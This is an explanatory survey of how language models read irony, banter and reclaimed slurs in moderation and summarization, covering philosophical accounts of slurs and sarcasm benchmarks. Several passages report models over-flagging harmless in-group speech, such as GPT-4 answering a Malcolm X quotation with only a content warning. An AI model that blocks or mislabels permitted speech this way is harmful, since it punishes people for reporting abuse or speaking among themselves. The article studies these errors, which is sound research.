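# How AI systems read irony, in-group slurs and reclaimed insults in moderation and summarization

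## What slurs, reclaimed words, irony and banter are

A slur disparages people for belonging to a group defined by, for example, race, religion, nationality or sexual orientation. Members of the targeted groups also use some slurs among themselves without contempt, and friends trade insults they don't mean. Companies now use language models to remove abusive posts and to summarize conversations for people who weren't part of them. For both tasks, the model has to distinguish contempt from in-group use and banter, usually from the text alone.

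In an example that the philosopher Claudia Bianchi published in 2014 and that Jusińska (2021) discusses in *Slur Reclamation*, Al tells Bob, "I'm sure Tom is an f-word," using the actual homophobic slur rather than "f-word." Al and Bob are friends, both gay, and Tom is a new colleague. Al is telling Bob that Tom is probably gay, and is making fun of the idea that anyone should think less of Tom for it.

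Changing one detail can change what the line means. If a straight manager writes it to another manager, it is contempt, and Tom may lose a promotion over it. If Al posts it to a company-wide channel, Tom is among the readers, most of whom do not know Al. If Bob has already asked Al to stop using the word, the line is a provocation. If Bob has just asked what the landlord said about the new tenant, Al may only be repeating the landlord.

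### Slurs, insults and quotation

An ordinary insult such as "idiot" targets one person, usually for something that person did. A slur targets people for what they are, so it also insults everyone else in the group. Bianchi (2024) draws this distinction in *Call me by my name* and follows the philosopher Rae Langton in separating several things that speakers do with slurs. Shouting a slur at a stranger is something like an assault. Using it about an absent person is propaganda, because it invites the listener to share the contempt. A slur can also subordinate people, as with the sign telling gay men to stay out that hung for decades at Barney's Beanery, a restaurant. What a speaker does with a slur therefore depends partly on who is listening, even when the words and the target stay the same.

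A slur can derogate people without upsetting anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of the n-word used at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which derogates Black people even if none of them is there to hear it. Whether anyone in the conversation took offence is therefore a weak test of whether a word was used to derogate.

Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means quoting or discussing it. Mentioning a word normally doesn't convey its meaning, so a person who writes that "Italian" has seven letters has said nothing about any Italian. But Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, point out that a slur in quotation marks keeps much of its power to hurt, which is why scholars who write about these words so often begin with an apology. In a pilot study that Bianchi ran with two colleagues in 2019, participants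 judged a speaker who reported somebody else's slur to be less offensive than one who used it outright, but still somewhat offensive.

A moderator who ignores the distinction between using a slur and quoting one will punish people for reporting abuse against them. Early tests of language models found errors of this kind. *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* (Boicel, 2024) describes a September 2023 test in which GPT-4 was given a direct quotation, containing the n-word, from a Malcolm X speech. GPT-4 returned a content warning with no information about the speaker or the history.

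### Irony, sarcasm and banter

Irony is saying something while signalling that one does not endorse it. Sarcasm is irony with a target, such as saying "great work, genius" to a colleague who has just deleted a file. There are three main accounts of how listeners recognize the signal.

Paul Grice's 1975 essay "Logic and Conversation" treats irony as saying the opposite of what one means. In his example, a man whose friend has betrayed a secret to a business rival says, "X is a fine friend." The listener knows about the betrayal and knows that the speaker knows. Since the speaker cannot believe what he has said but is plainly trying to communicate something, the listener looks for the most obvious related thought, which is the opposite one. To follow this, a reader needs to know the facts and to know that the speaker knows them too. Grice later saw that this was not enough. If someone points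 at a car with a smashed window and says "look, that car has all its windows intact", the remark is obviously false, but it is baffling rather than ironic because it expresses no attitude.

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argue that an ironic speaker echoes someone else's thought, or a hope or norm that people generally hold, and shows that they reject it. "Lovely day for a picnic," said in the rain, echoes the friend who suggested the picnic. This explains why the reverse case is harder, which Grice's account does not. "What awful weather" falls flat on a sunny day unless somebody had forecast rain, because otherwise there is nothing to echo. To understand the irony, the reader must be able to tell whose thought it is and how the speaker feels about it.

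Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued in 1984 that an ironic speaker is pretending. The speaker plays someone who would say such a thing seriously to a listener who would believe it, and trusts the real listener to recognize the pretense. This account fits Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, which recommends that the Irish poor sell their babies as food, more easily than the echo account does, because nobody had made that proposal for Swift to echo. Under the pretense account, readers have to know enough about the writer to distinguish the writer's views from those of the role. When they don't, someone who meant what they said can claim afterwards that it was only a joke.

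Banter, which linguists also call mock impoliteness, is the exchange of insults between people who take them as friendly. An insult meant as friendly is not banter if the other person takes it as an attack, so the best evidence is often the reply. Banter can include slurs. Bianchi separates "friendship contexts", in which members of a group use the slur for endearment or solidarity without a political purpose, from political ones, in which activists and artists deliberately take over the word.

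### Three accounts of reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is a slur that members of the group it targeted use among themselves, or about themselves, without contempt. Philosophers disagree about what happens to the word when it is used this way. The dispute matters somewhat in practice because the answer a moderator accepts affects what evidence they look for.

Bianchi (2014) answers by applying the echo account of irony. The word keeps its derogatory meaning. When Al uses it for Tom, he echoes the norm that gay people deserve derision and makes clear that he rejects that norm, though he seriously asserts that Tom is gay. The rejection can be playful or furious. Readers must know that the speaker rejects the bigot's view, and Al's being gay makes this clear because, in Bianchi's words (quoted by Jusińska), "in-group membership is per se strong evidence". Outsiders (the out-group) may reject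 the norm just as firmly, but they can seldom make that unmistakable, least of all to someone who overhears.

Robin Jeshion objects that echoing a slur does not remove its hateful force. If every friendly use of a slur depends on its hateful meaning, friendly uses cannot explain how "queer" stopped being an insult and became part of the name of university departments. Besides, many people who call themselves queer do so sincerely, without mocking anybody. Jusińska replies that the echo is an early stage of a longer process. Insiders first throw the word back in mockery or anger, then begin to identify with that defiant use, then imitate one another until it becomes a convention. Outsiders eventually notice the new use and adopt it, leave it alone or water it down. The history of "queer" fits this account fairly well. The flyer "Queers Read This", which activists handed out at New York's 1990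 Pride parade, was openly confrontational, and only later did the wider public adopt the word as a mild umbrella term. But Jusińska thereby concedes that a person who writes "queer" today is usually neither echoing anyone nor being ironic.

Jeshion thinks a reclaimed word acquires a new meaning alongside the old one, in one of two ways. In *pride reclamation*, the group offers the word to everyone as a respectable name for itself, as with "queer" and "Black". In *insular reclamation*, the group reserves the word for expressing comradeship among its members in the face of a hostile world. Jeshion's examples are the n-word and the b-word. Insular uses begin as irony and become conventional, while pride uses are direct from the start, and the people who begin them attach pride to the word through open statements, intonation, gesture and being visible. The old meaning remains in use throughout.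 Antony, in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, likewise notes that reclaimed words still give offence when people use them as slurs. On this view, a reader has to know which kind of reclamation the word has undergone and, if it is insular, whether the speaker belongs to the group.

If the n-word has a friendly meaning, we need to explain why outsiders can't use it, since anyone can use "bank" to mean the side of a river. Ritchie (2017), in *Social Identity, Indexicality, and the Appropriation of Slurs*, calls this problem the Appropriation Worry and proposes that the friendly meaning contains a hidden "we". On this account, a woman who warmly calls a friend the b-word is saying something like "one of us women". A man can't use the word in this sense because he isn't part of that "we".

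The answer is simple, but some exceptions are hard to fit. Cepollaro and López de Sa (2022), in *Who Reclaims Slurs?*, present evidence that outsiders can successfully reclaim slurs in special circumstances. Ritchie leaves room for people with "insider status" who are not members of the group. If "we" can include a trusted friend, the speaker's relationship to the listener may matter more than the speaker's demographic group.

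Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed in 2013 that slurs are prohibited words with no special meaning, and that a speaker offends by breaking the prohibition. This would explain why even a quoted slur can offend. Prohibitions tend to have exceptions, and this one has an exception for members of the targeted group. On this view, a reader needs to know who is speaking and whether the occasion falls under the exception, while the speaker's attitude matters little.

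Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, accepts that breaking a taboo offends the people who care about the taboo, but denies that this explains derogation. When a speaker at a Klan rally uses a slur for Black people, nobody there minds the word, yet the speaker still degrades Black people. By the same reasoning, an exemption from the taboo would explain why Al's friends are not offended, but not why Al has not degraded Tom.

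Lepore no longer holds the old view. He and Una Stojnić now argue that a slur's offensiveness belongs to its *articulations*, meaning its sound and spelling, through the associations that history has attached to them. Their best evidence comes from cases where no slur is used. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California, lecturing on filler words, pronounced a common Mandarin one that sounds like the n-word. A group of students said that it had caused them pain, although he had explained beforehand which word he was about to say. The view also fits the dispute over whether the n-word with a final "-a" is more acceptable among Black speakers than the form with "-er". Stojnić and Lepore add that either form is offensive from an outsider.

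Jeshion answers that a theory may combine several explanations, with meaning accounting for the derogation, and taboo, stereotype and history for the rest of the harm. Hom (2025), in *Inflammatory Content*, also defends accounts based on meaning and argues that they can handle reclamation. Cepollaro (2018), in *Negative or Positive?*, found shortcomings in the deflationary, two-meaning and echoic approaches alike. A designer who builds a system around any one of these theories is therefore taking a side in an open debate.

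These accounts agree that it matters who is speaking. Bianchi treats group membership as evidence of the speaker's attitude, Ritchie treats it as a condition on what the word can mean, and Anderson and Lepore treat it as a licence to use the word. But membership alone does not make a use inoffensive. People also use slurs in earnest against their own group. Bianchi lists several, mostly names of foods that are dark on the outside and white inside, which members of minorities use to punish one another for supposed racial betrayal.

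### What a listener has to go on

Al's friends understand him because they hear his voice and have known him for years, not because they reason through any of these theories. The table lists the cues people rely on and marks which are available to a model that receives only text.

| Cue | What it helps settle | Does it survive in text? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of voice | Whether the speaker is mocking, playing or serious | No; capitals, punctuation and emoji carry a little of it |
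| Face and gesture | The same | No, apart from emoji |
| Spelling of the slur | Whether this may be an in-group form | Yes, though outsiders can type it too |
| Nearby words, such as "he called me" or "proud to be" | Use or mention; pride or contempt | Yes |
| Earlier messages and the reply | What the line answers, and how the other person took it | Only if the operator includes the thread |
| Shared history | Whether these people always talk like this | Rarely; a long thread gives hints |
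| Speaker's identity | Whether the speaker is in the group | Only if the speaker mentions it or a profile comes with the text |
| Audience | Who the speaker expected to read it | Partly, if the operator names the channel or group |

Most of the rows that end in "only if" depend on a decision by the people who run the system. Researchers often train and test such systems on data with even less context. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, observe that many hate-speech datasets leave out the speaker's intent, the audience and the relationship between the parties. Although their own study is about this problem, they still removed links and user handles from posts and turned emoticons into verbal descriptions. Removing handles is justified on privacy grounds, but it also removes one of the few ways to find out who the speaker is.

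### Two tasks and two errors

In moderation, a person or an automated system has to choose whether to leave a post up, hide it, remove it or warn its author, even when it is unclear how the post should be read. Many operators now give part of this work to a guard model, a language model built to judge whether text breaks a safety policy.

A summary describes a conversation to a reader who may never see the original. Unlike a moderation decision, it can leave the judgment to the reader, for example by reporting that Al used a slur for gay men, that Al has said he is gay and that Bob laughed. But a summary is also harder to check, because a reader without the original has nothing to compare it with, whereas the author of a removed post knows what the post contained.

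AI systems can make the same two mistakes in moderation and summarization. Over-flagging is treating harmless speech as hateful. For example, a moderation system might delete Al's message, or a summary might tell the personnel department that Al directed homophobic abuse at a colleague. Under-flagging is treating hateful speech as harmless. A moderation system that under-flags leaves the abuse up, while a summary launders it, which means describing hateful speech in terms that make it look harmless. Weeks of slurs against Tom might be summarized as "some teasing about his private life".

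### Counting errors and agreement

Researchers measure these mistakes against the judgments of annotators, people who label texts used to train or test a system. In a hypothetical example, annotators read 100 messages that each contain a slur and judge 20 hateful and 80 harmless. A system then flags 30 of the 100.

| | Annotators: hateful | Annotators: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 15 | 15 | 30 |
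| System passes | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged messages that were hateful, here 15 of 30, or 0.50, and over-flagging lowers it. *Recall* is the share of hateful messages that the system flagged, here 15 of 20, or 0.75, and under-flagging lowers it. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two (twice their product divided by their sum), here 0.60. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low. The *macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes, here 0.60 and 0.87, which gives 0.73.

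Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a system flags messages. The system above agrees with the annotators on 80 of 100 messages, but a system that never flagged anything would too.

Precision also depends on where the system is used. In a forum where gay men use the f-word with each other all day, there might be 800 harmless messages alongside the same 20 hateful ones. At the same error rates as before, the system would wrongly flag 150 messages and correctly flag 15, so its precision would drop from 0.50 to 0.09.

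All of this assumes that the annotators are right, or at least that they agree. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two labellers after allowing for chance. The system and the annotators in the table, treated as two labellers, agree on 80% of the messages. If each had assigned the same totals at random, they would agree on 62%, with 6% from both choosing "hateful" (0.30 times 0.20) and 56% from both choosing "harmless" (0.70 times 0.80). Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here is 0.18 over 0.38, or 0.47. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It uses the same scale and also gives 0.47 for this table, but it can handle any number of labellers, including those who skipped some texts.

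Measured agreement on reclaimed slurs can be far lower. Chance and colleagues asked members of the communities concerned to label 100 texts for each of three slurs, and collected 21 completed sets of labels. Alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The sample was small and the annotators were untrained, but they were insiders, whose judgment is supposed to settle such cases. Not knowing the author's identity explained little of the disagreement. On whether to report a text as hate speech, alpha was 0.18 when annotators assumed the author belonged to the group and 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider.

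## How language models read sarcasm

Even members of the same community often disagree about how a reclaimed slur is being used. Sarcasm is somewhat easier to study, because researchers can ask authors what they meant and compare a model's answer with theirs. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, did this with Twitter users. One user had thanked a writer "for being so entertaining at the Edinburgh signings", adding that they had made their flight and would have plenty of time to read. The user was furious, because the writer had berated them in front of a large audience and accused them of lying about flying to Singapore straight after the signing. A stranger has no way to tell this from the message, which looks like fan mail.

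### From a line of text to a label

To interpret this tweet correctly, a reader has to compare what the words say with how people would normally feel about what happened, then work out what the author was trying to do. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) describes a system that handles these steps separately. One language model scores the words alone, from −1 (strongly negative) to 1 (strongly positive). Another describes a situation in which somebody might say them, and a third scores how people would normally feel in that situation. The system compares the two scores to measure the mismatch, and another model scores how well a sarcastic intention fits. A logistic regression (a weighted formula fitted to labelled examples) turns the mismatch and the intention score into a probability of sarcasm.

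They define a text as sarcastic when *M*, the score of its words, and *E*, the normal feeling about the situation, have different signs. Anything within 0.05 of zero counts as neutral. Suppose the words of the book-signing tweet score 0.8. A model that receives only the tweet will probably treat the signing as pleasant and set *E* at, say, 0.7. Both numbers are positive, so it labels the tweet "not sarcastic". If the model also receives an earlier message, "That author just called me a liar in front of the whole queue," *E* drops to perhaps −0.8. The signs now differ, so the model labels the tweet sarcastic and interprets the thanks as a complaint.

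Without that message, the model gets the situation wrong. The other steps can fail even when the situation is clear, because the normal feeling about an event depends on who is having it. *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wrote "that was a day I had been looking forward to" after West Ham beat Chelsea. The writer meant it, but the best system of that year labeled it sarcastic. A reader who mistook the writer for a Chelsea supporter would also see sarcasm, because the words don't match how a Chelsea supporter would normally feel about the loss.

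Comparing signs is also a crude test. Understatement and overstatement change the strength of a feeling but not its direction, so the signs may well agree. These two types made up 76 of the 777 sarcastic tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected.

Even a real mismatch between words and situation doesn't show what the speaker intended. An employee who answers a harsh review with "thanks, really useful feedback" may be bitter, polite or grateful. The words and the situation are the same in all three cases, so a model has to infer the intent from whatever information it has about the employee.

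Most models don't visibly go through these steps. A typical test asks for a 1 or a 0 and forbids any explanation, so the steps are better treated as a list of things that can go wrong than as a description of what happens inside the model. *Nek Minit* (Singh, Srirag and Joshi, 2025) required models to explain the sarcasm, but also let them answer that a text was not sarcastic or that they needed more context. Letting a model look up outside knowledge reduced the failures caused by missing context. Such lookups should help with a reference to an Australian politician, but they won't help with a quarrel at a book signing that nobody wrote about.

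### Hashtags, readers and authors

Asking authors whether they were being sarcastic is slow, so for years researchers mostly used labels that were easier to collect. The easiest method counts a tweet as sarcastic if it carries a tag such as "#sarcasm". This mislabels complaints about sarcasm as sarcastic and counts every untagged tweet as sincere. The sarcasm it collects may also be atypical, since some people add the tag because readers would otherwise miss the joke.

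The main alternative to relying on tags is to have outside readers label the texts, but they often disagree with the tags. Oprea and Magdy checked an older dataset whose builders had removed the tags before showing the tweets to annotators. They could still retrieve 831 of the tagged tweets, and the annotators had judged 486 of those (58%) not to be sarcastic. Presumably some tags weren't meant as labels and some annotators missed the sarcasm, but we can't tell from these numbers how often each happened.

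For *iSarcasm*, each participant supplied one sarcastic tweet and three sincere ones, then explained the sarcastic one and restated it plainly. After checks, the dataset had 777 sarcastic and 3,707 sincere tweets. The majority vote of three outside readers matched the writers' own labels with an F1 of only 0.616. Detection models that had scored up to 0.874 on older datasets reached at most 0.364 on this one. Sarcasm was rarer here than in several of the older datasets, which lowers F1. The gap is too large for rarity alone to explain, but it probably exaggerates how much those models had relied on obvious cases.

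*Reactive Supervision* (2020) introduced a way to collect authors' own sarcasm labels in bulk, by finding conversations in which someone later writes something like "I was being sarcastic". The method records what readers perceived as well as what authors intended. Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues point out that people mostly say this after somebody has misunderstood them, so the method may collect too many confusing cases.

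Tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, later closed much of the gap. *SemEval-2022 Task 6* (Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that used 1,400 English test texts, 200 of them sarcastic according to their writers. The best entry combined three tuned models and reached an F1 of 0.605. When Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues had five native speakers judge each of the same texts, the majority vote scored 0.613 and individual readers scored 0.523. The best entry therefore identified the writers' intent better than a typical stranger did, though neither did it well.

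Whether sarcasm should be labeled by what the writer meant or by how readers understood it depends on how the label will be used. Whether the writer is to blame for a message depends largely on what they meant, while whether it hurt anyone depends on how people took it. Oprea and Magdy suggest that opinion research needs the writer's intention, but that hate-speech detection should also consider how different audiences might read a post. A dataset with only one kind of label can't be used to measure how often intention and interpretation differ.

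### Scores since 2025

The highest recent scores come from text whose sarcasm can be understood without background knowledge. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 low-cost models in September 2025 on 1,000 invented posts about academic research. One post praises a study whose main result holds up "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". A reader who knows that a sound result shouldn't depend on one participant will see that the praise is mockery. Only 12 of the 59 models detected the mockery, and the rest classified the post as genuine praise.

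The best models agreed with the reference labels on nearly every post, with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 99.6% and GPT-5 Mini at 99.0%. Half the posts were sarcastic ones that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind early ChatGPT, had misread. The ten best models recognized between 96% and 100% of these, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognized 4%. An organization that runs a small model on its own machines to keep its messages private may therefore detect sarcasm much less reliably than it would with the best models.

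But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these posts, and the set includes only those that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all labeled the same way. Haman then checked every label by hand. This makes the labels stable, as Haman intended, but it also removes any post on which capable models disagree. A score near 100% shows that a cheap model can match expensive ones on clear cases. It also means that older claims that language models can't handle sarcasm, including many based on GPT-3.5 Turbo, are out of date for self-contained text.

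Scores are much lower on comments that people wrote for one another. For *BESSTIE*, Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit comments in Australian, British and Indian English and had a native speaker of each variety label them. They tuned nine models, including Mistral Small, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B, on each variety in turn. The average macro-F1 for sarcasm was 0.62 for Australian, 0.58 for British and 0.56 for Indian English. Mistral Small tied for the best score across the three varieties, 0.68, with a much smaller multilingual version of BERT, an older type of language model.

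Srirag and colleagues conclude that models handle Indian English worse than Australian or British English. They may be right, since the texts that Mistral misread in their tests of sarcasm and sentiment included many Indian dialect features. But the sarcasm gap is small, and the rarity of sarcasm in the Indian comments could also explain it. Sarcasm made up 42% of the Australian comments, 22% of the British and 13% of the Indian. The scores follow the same order, and rarity alone can lower F1. Agreement on the sarcasm labels was also only moderate. When a second native speaker relabelled 50 texts from each variety, kappa was 0.47 for Australian, 0.51 for Indian and 0.63 for British English.

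The clearer finding is that training Mistral on sarcasm from one variety of English improved its score on that variety and lowered its score on the others. If that holds more widely, a company that tunes a moderation model on complaints from its British users could make it less accurate for its Indian users.

Tuning can also make a small model look better at sarcasm than it is. In *Small Wins Big*, Majumder and Sen (2026) tested models on Hinglish, which mixes Hindi and English in one sentence. DistilBERT, a small model, reached 84% accuracy after tuning. The best general model, Llama 3.1 given a few worked examples, reached 62%, and Mistral, Gemma 3 and Phi-4 did worse.

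The texts were newspaper headlines that Gemini 2.5 Pro had translated from English. Headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical paper, were labeled sarcastic, and those from *The Huffington Post* were labeled sincere. DistilBERT was trained on 18,760 English headlines from these two sources and 2,342 translated ones, so it had many examples from which to learn what an *Onion* headline looks like. When trained and tuned on English headlines alone, it reached only 64%. The study is good evidence that a small model can learn a narrow task with little compute in a language mix that has little data, but it provides little evidence about whether DistilBERT would understand one Hinglish speaker teasing another.

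### Scoring a spread of opinions

All of these tests assume one right answer per text. When readers disagree about a joke, it can be more useful to predict how they will divide. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition, or LeWiDi, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe, scored systems on this. It used two datasets about irony and sarcasm:

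- The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus has about 7,000 English replies to described situations. Between four and six observers rated each reply from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely). According to *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), a paper from one of the competing teams, the people who wrote the replies rated them too.
- MultiPICo has 18,778 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and Twitter in nine languages. On average, about five annotators said whether each reply was ironic.

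In one item from the sarcasm corpus, Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four observers rated it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The target is therefore a distribution with half its weight on 1, a quarter on 2 and a quarter on 3. The competition measured a prediction's error by its *Wasserstein distance* from the target, which is the least work needed to turn the predicted distribution into the target distribution. Work is the amount of weight moved times the number of steps it moves.

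| Predicted ratings | Weight that has to move | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All on 1 | 0.25 by one step, 0.25 by two steps | 0.75 |
| Half on 1, half on 2 | 0.25 by one step | 0.25 |
| Half on 1, half on 6 | 0.25 by four steps, 0.25 by three steps | 1.75 |

A test that kept only the most common rating would give a perfect score to the prediction in the top row, even though that prediction doesn't reflect that half the observers heard at least a little sarcasm. The prediction in the bottom row includes disagreement but greatly overstates it, and it scores worst.

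The winning system, Opt-ICL, had an average distance of 0.746 on this corpus, about the same as the top row. Always predicting the most common distribution in the training data gave 1.170. Opt-ICL did better than that baseline, but its typical prediction was still about as far off as one that ignores all disagreement about Steve.

For yes-or-no labels, the competition used the *Manhattan distance*, which adds up the differences between the predicted and real shares. If three of five annotators call a reply ironic and a system predicts 80%, it is wrong by 0.2 on "ironic" and 0.2 on "not ironic", for a distance of 0.4. The best system's average distance on MultiPICo was 0.422, which means its predictions of the share of people who would see irony were off by about 21 percentage points on average. This is a modest improvement over making the same prediction for every reply, which gave an error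 of about 26 points.

Systems could also try to predict what each annotator would answer. On MultiPICo, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. Earlier ratings by the same person improved Opt-ICL's predictions the most. Adding age, gender and other background information made almost no difference, although another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller tuned model. Every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well any system would predict a new person's answers.

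### Whether reasoning step by step helps

*Chain-of-thought* prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, has had mixed results with sarcasm. The method seems natural if reading sarcasm takes several steps, but its success appears to depend on which steps the model takes.

*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods, mostly using GPT-4o, on four datasets of political debate, tweets and television dialogue. The paper's own system first retrieves three sarcastic and three sincere examples similar to the text, with a written reason for each label. A planner then decides whether the text looks like a broken expectation, a reference that needs outside knowledge, or simple irony. It sends the text to models with different instructions, such as one that looks for exaggeration and one that checks facts, and a final model weighs their reports.

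| Method | Macro-F1, average of four datasets | Macro-F1, television dialogue only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 0.678 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 0.557 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o, chain of contradiction | 0.707 | 0.685 |
| RAM-SD without retrieved examples | 0.751 | 0.693 |
| RAM-SD | 0.777 | 0.693 |
| DC-Net, a specialized network from 2021 | 0.731 | 0.714 |

General chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-4o much worse at detecting sarcasm. A step-by-step prompt designed for the task, called chain of contradiction, helped a little, and the multi-agent system helped more. The multi-agent system's advantage was smallest on television dialogue, the only one of the four datasets that includes earlier lines of conversation. Retrieved examples added nothing there, and the older specialized network did better. Retrieval helped most on tweets, where it raised the score from 0.809 to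 0.871. The examples may have partly taught the system how that dataset's annotators used the label, which would not help in a new group chat.

Another experiment using the same television dialogue seems at first to contradict this. In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked five models to sort lines into seven types of sarcasm, such as deadpan, polite and self-deprecating, or to say that a line wasn't sarcastic. Chain of thought raised the accuracy of all five. GPT-4o went from 48% to 55%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate, went from 51% to 57%.

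Much of that accuracy came from answering "not sarcastic". With chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about 91% of the lines that weren't sarcastic, but it identified each type of sarcasm correctly at most 33% of the time. Its macro-F1, which counts rare types as much as common ones, fell from 0.30 to 0.25. Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick also lost macro-F1, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 gained. If written reasoning pushes some models towards "not sarcastic", it will raise accuracy where that answer is often correct and lower it where sarcasm and sincerity are equally common. This could explain part of the difference between the two experiments, though neither tested it directly.

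*Sarc7* tests how well models classify sarcasm into seven types. The best macro-F1 was 0.37, from Gemini 2.5, while a person trained on the same definitions scored 0.67 against the reference labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the types overlap and are hard to tell apart, and moderators rarely need to distinguish polite from brooding sarcasm. But the earlier yes-or-no benchmarks, including SarcasmBench, could not show how unevenly the models performed across types.

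These experiments used models that are now old, and none of the evaluations described here included a model released in 2026. Newer models often reason before answering without a special prompt, so chain of thought may not hurt their performance as it hurt GPT-4o's. Haman's results suggest that newer models would do better on self-contained sarcasm. But reasoning can't recover an event that nobody mentioned, and the tests don't show whether newer models would do better when necessary information is missing.

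### Sarcasm where people see none

A model that misses sarcasm reads contempt as praise, and it makes the opposite mistake when it detects sarcasm that isn't there. The 2022 comparison with human readers lets us count both mistakes by treating the authors' own labels as correct.

| | Majority of five readers | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic texts recognized, out of 200 | 161 | 128 |
| Sincere texts called sarcastic, out of 1,200 | 164 | 95 |

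In this test, people saw sarcasm where there was none more often than the system did, but they also found more of the actual sarcasm. The F1 scores were nearly equal, so they don't show this difference. The readers knew they were looking for sarcasm, which may have made them suspicious. A moderator reading reported posts may be in a similar position.

The prompt can also change the balance between recognizing sarcasm and finding it where there is none. Besides using chain of thought, Gao and colleagues asked models to name the emotion of the situation, then the emotion of the line, and look for a clash. This helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognize most types of sarcasm, but it then found sarcasm in about 34% of the lines that had none, compared with 9% with chain of thought and 5% for the trained person.

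All five models in *Sarc7* made the same mistake on a scene from a television comedy. Howard tells his friend Raj that Bernadette has taken the dog out. Raj asks whether they walked down Liars' Lane, "a lane frequented by liars", and calls Howard a big liar. The annotators treated the last line as playful and not sarcastic, but the models labeled it obnoxious sarcasm, the rude kind aimed at another person. The question about the lane is arguably sarcastic, so the models weren't wildly wrong. But they treated an insult between friends as hostile, even though they were given the earlier lines.

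Haman's weaker models mostly made the opposite mistake and missed sarcasm. On average, the 59 models tested recognized 94% of genuine praise but only 52% of sarcastic criticism. The direction of the error therefore changes with the model, the prompt and the material, so an operator can't safely assume that a published benchmark's error rate will apply to its own system.

### From public benchmarks to private groups

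None of these datasets records conversation within a private group, and most favour sarcasm that strangers can understand. Television writers need millions of viewers to understand their sarcasm. Participants in the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus replied to an imagined person, with whom they had no history. Srirag and colleagues, like Chance and colleagues, removed user identifiers from their data. *iSarcasm* is the main exception because its tweets were chosen without regard to whether outsiders would understand them, and both people and models did badly on it.

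Friends and colleagues can rely on much more context. If Steve's coworkers know that he spent the morning blaming them for his own mistake, a flat "hi" may be plainly sarcastic to everyone in the room, but the four observers who rated it mostly took it as just a greeting. With slurs, people also need this kind of knowledge to tell whether the speaker is mocking a bigot or agreeing with one, and none of the scores above measures that.

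Without the thread, a model's best answer for a line like this is often that it can't tell. Most of the tests above don't accept that answer. *Nek Minit* allows it, but all of its test texts are sarcastic and the expected output is always an explanation, so a model that asks for the missing message still gives the wrong kind of answer.

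## How language models read reclaimed slurs

Interpreting a reclaimed slur often depends on missing information about who wrote the post. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by having people judge the same posts twice, once assuming that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming that the writer didn't.

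### One post, two possible authors

The researchers started with tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. From these, they picked ones that seemed to use a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, had rated highly toxic. Replacing each slur with a blank gave them 109 templates, including one in which the writer wishes for "another ___ coworker". They filled the blanks with eight words in turn, including "queer" and the f-word, and called the result QueerReclaimLex.

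Six transgender or non-binary annotators scored these posts for harm, two to each post. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if an insider had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had. For most of the posts, the right decision therefore depends on whether the writer is an insider, which the post may not show. The researchers left out 88 posts on which the two annotators gave opposite answers, so the test is somewhat easier than real moderation.

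GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B did badly at identifying harmful posts when given only the post. GPT-3.5 flagged 97% of the posts that annotators considered harmful even from an insider, but only 18% of its flags were correct, compared with about 16% if it had flagged every post. Telling the models that an insider had written the post helped little, and no model's F1 rose above 0.39. Adding four worked examples with explanations raised F1 to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for Llama 2, but lowered Mistral's from 0.36 to 0.30.

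The models also relied too much on the particular slur. The slur used to fill the blank explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' scores, but at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores when the model was given only the post.

The models scored lowest on 464 posts whose wording showed that an insider had written them, such as one that says "some of us are actually really dumb". No model's F1 exceeded 0.24 on these posts. F1 was bound to be low because very few of them were harmful (about 15, judging by the published recall figures). But GPT-3.5 flagged more than half of the 464, so it failed to use evidence that was plain to the annotators. All three models are now several generations old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

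### Reclaimed or not, in three languages

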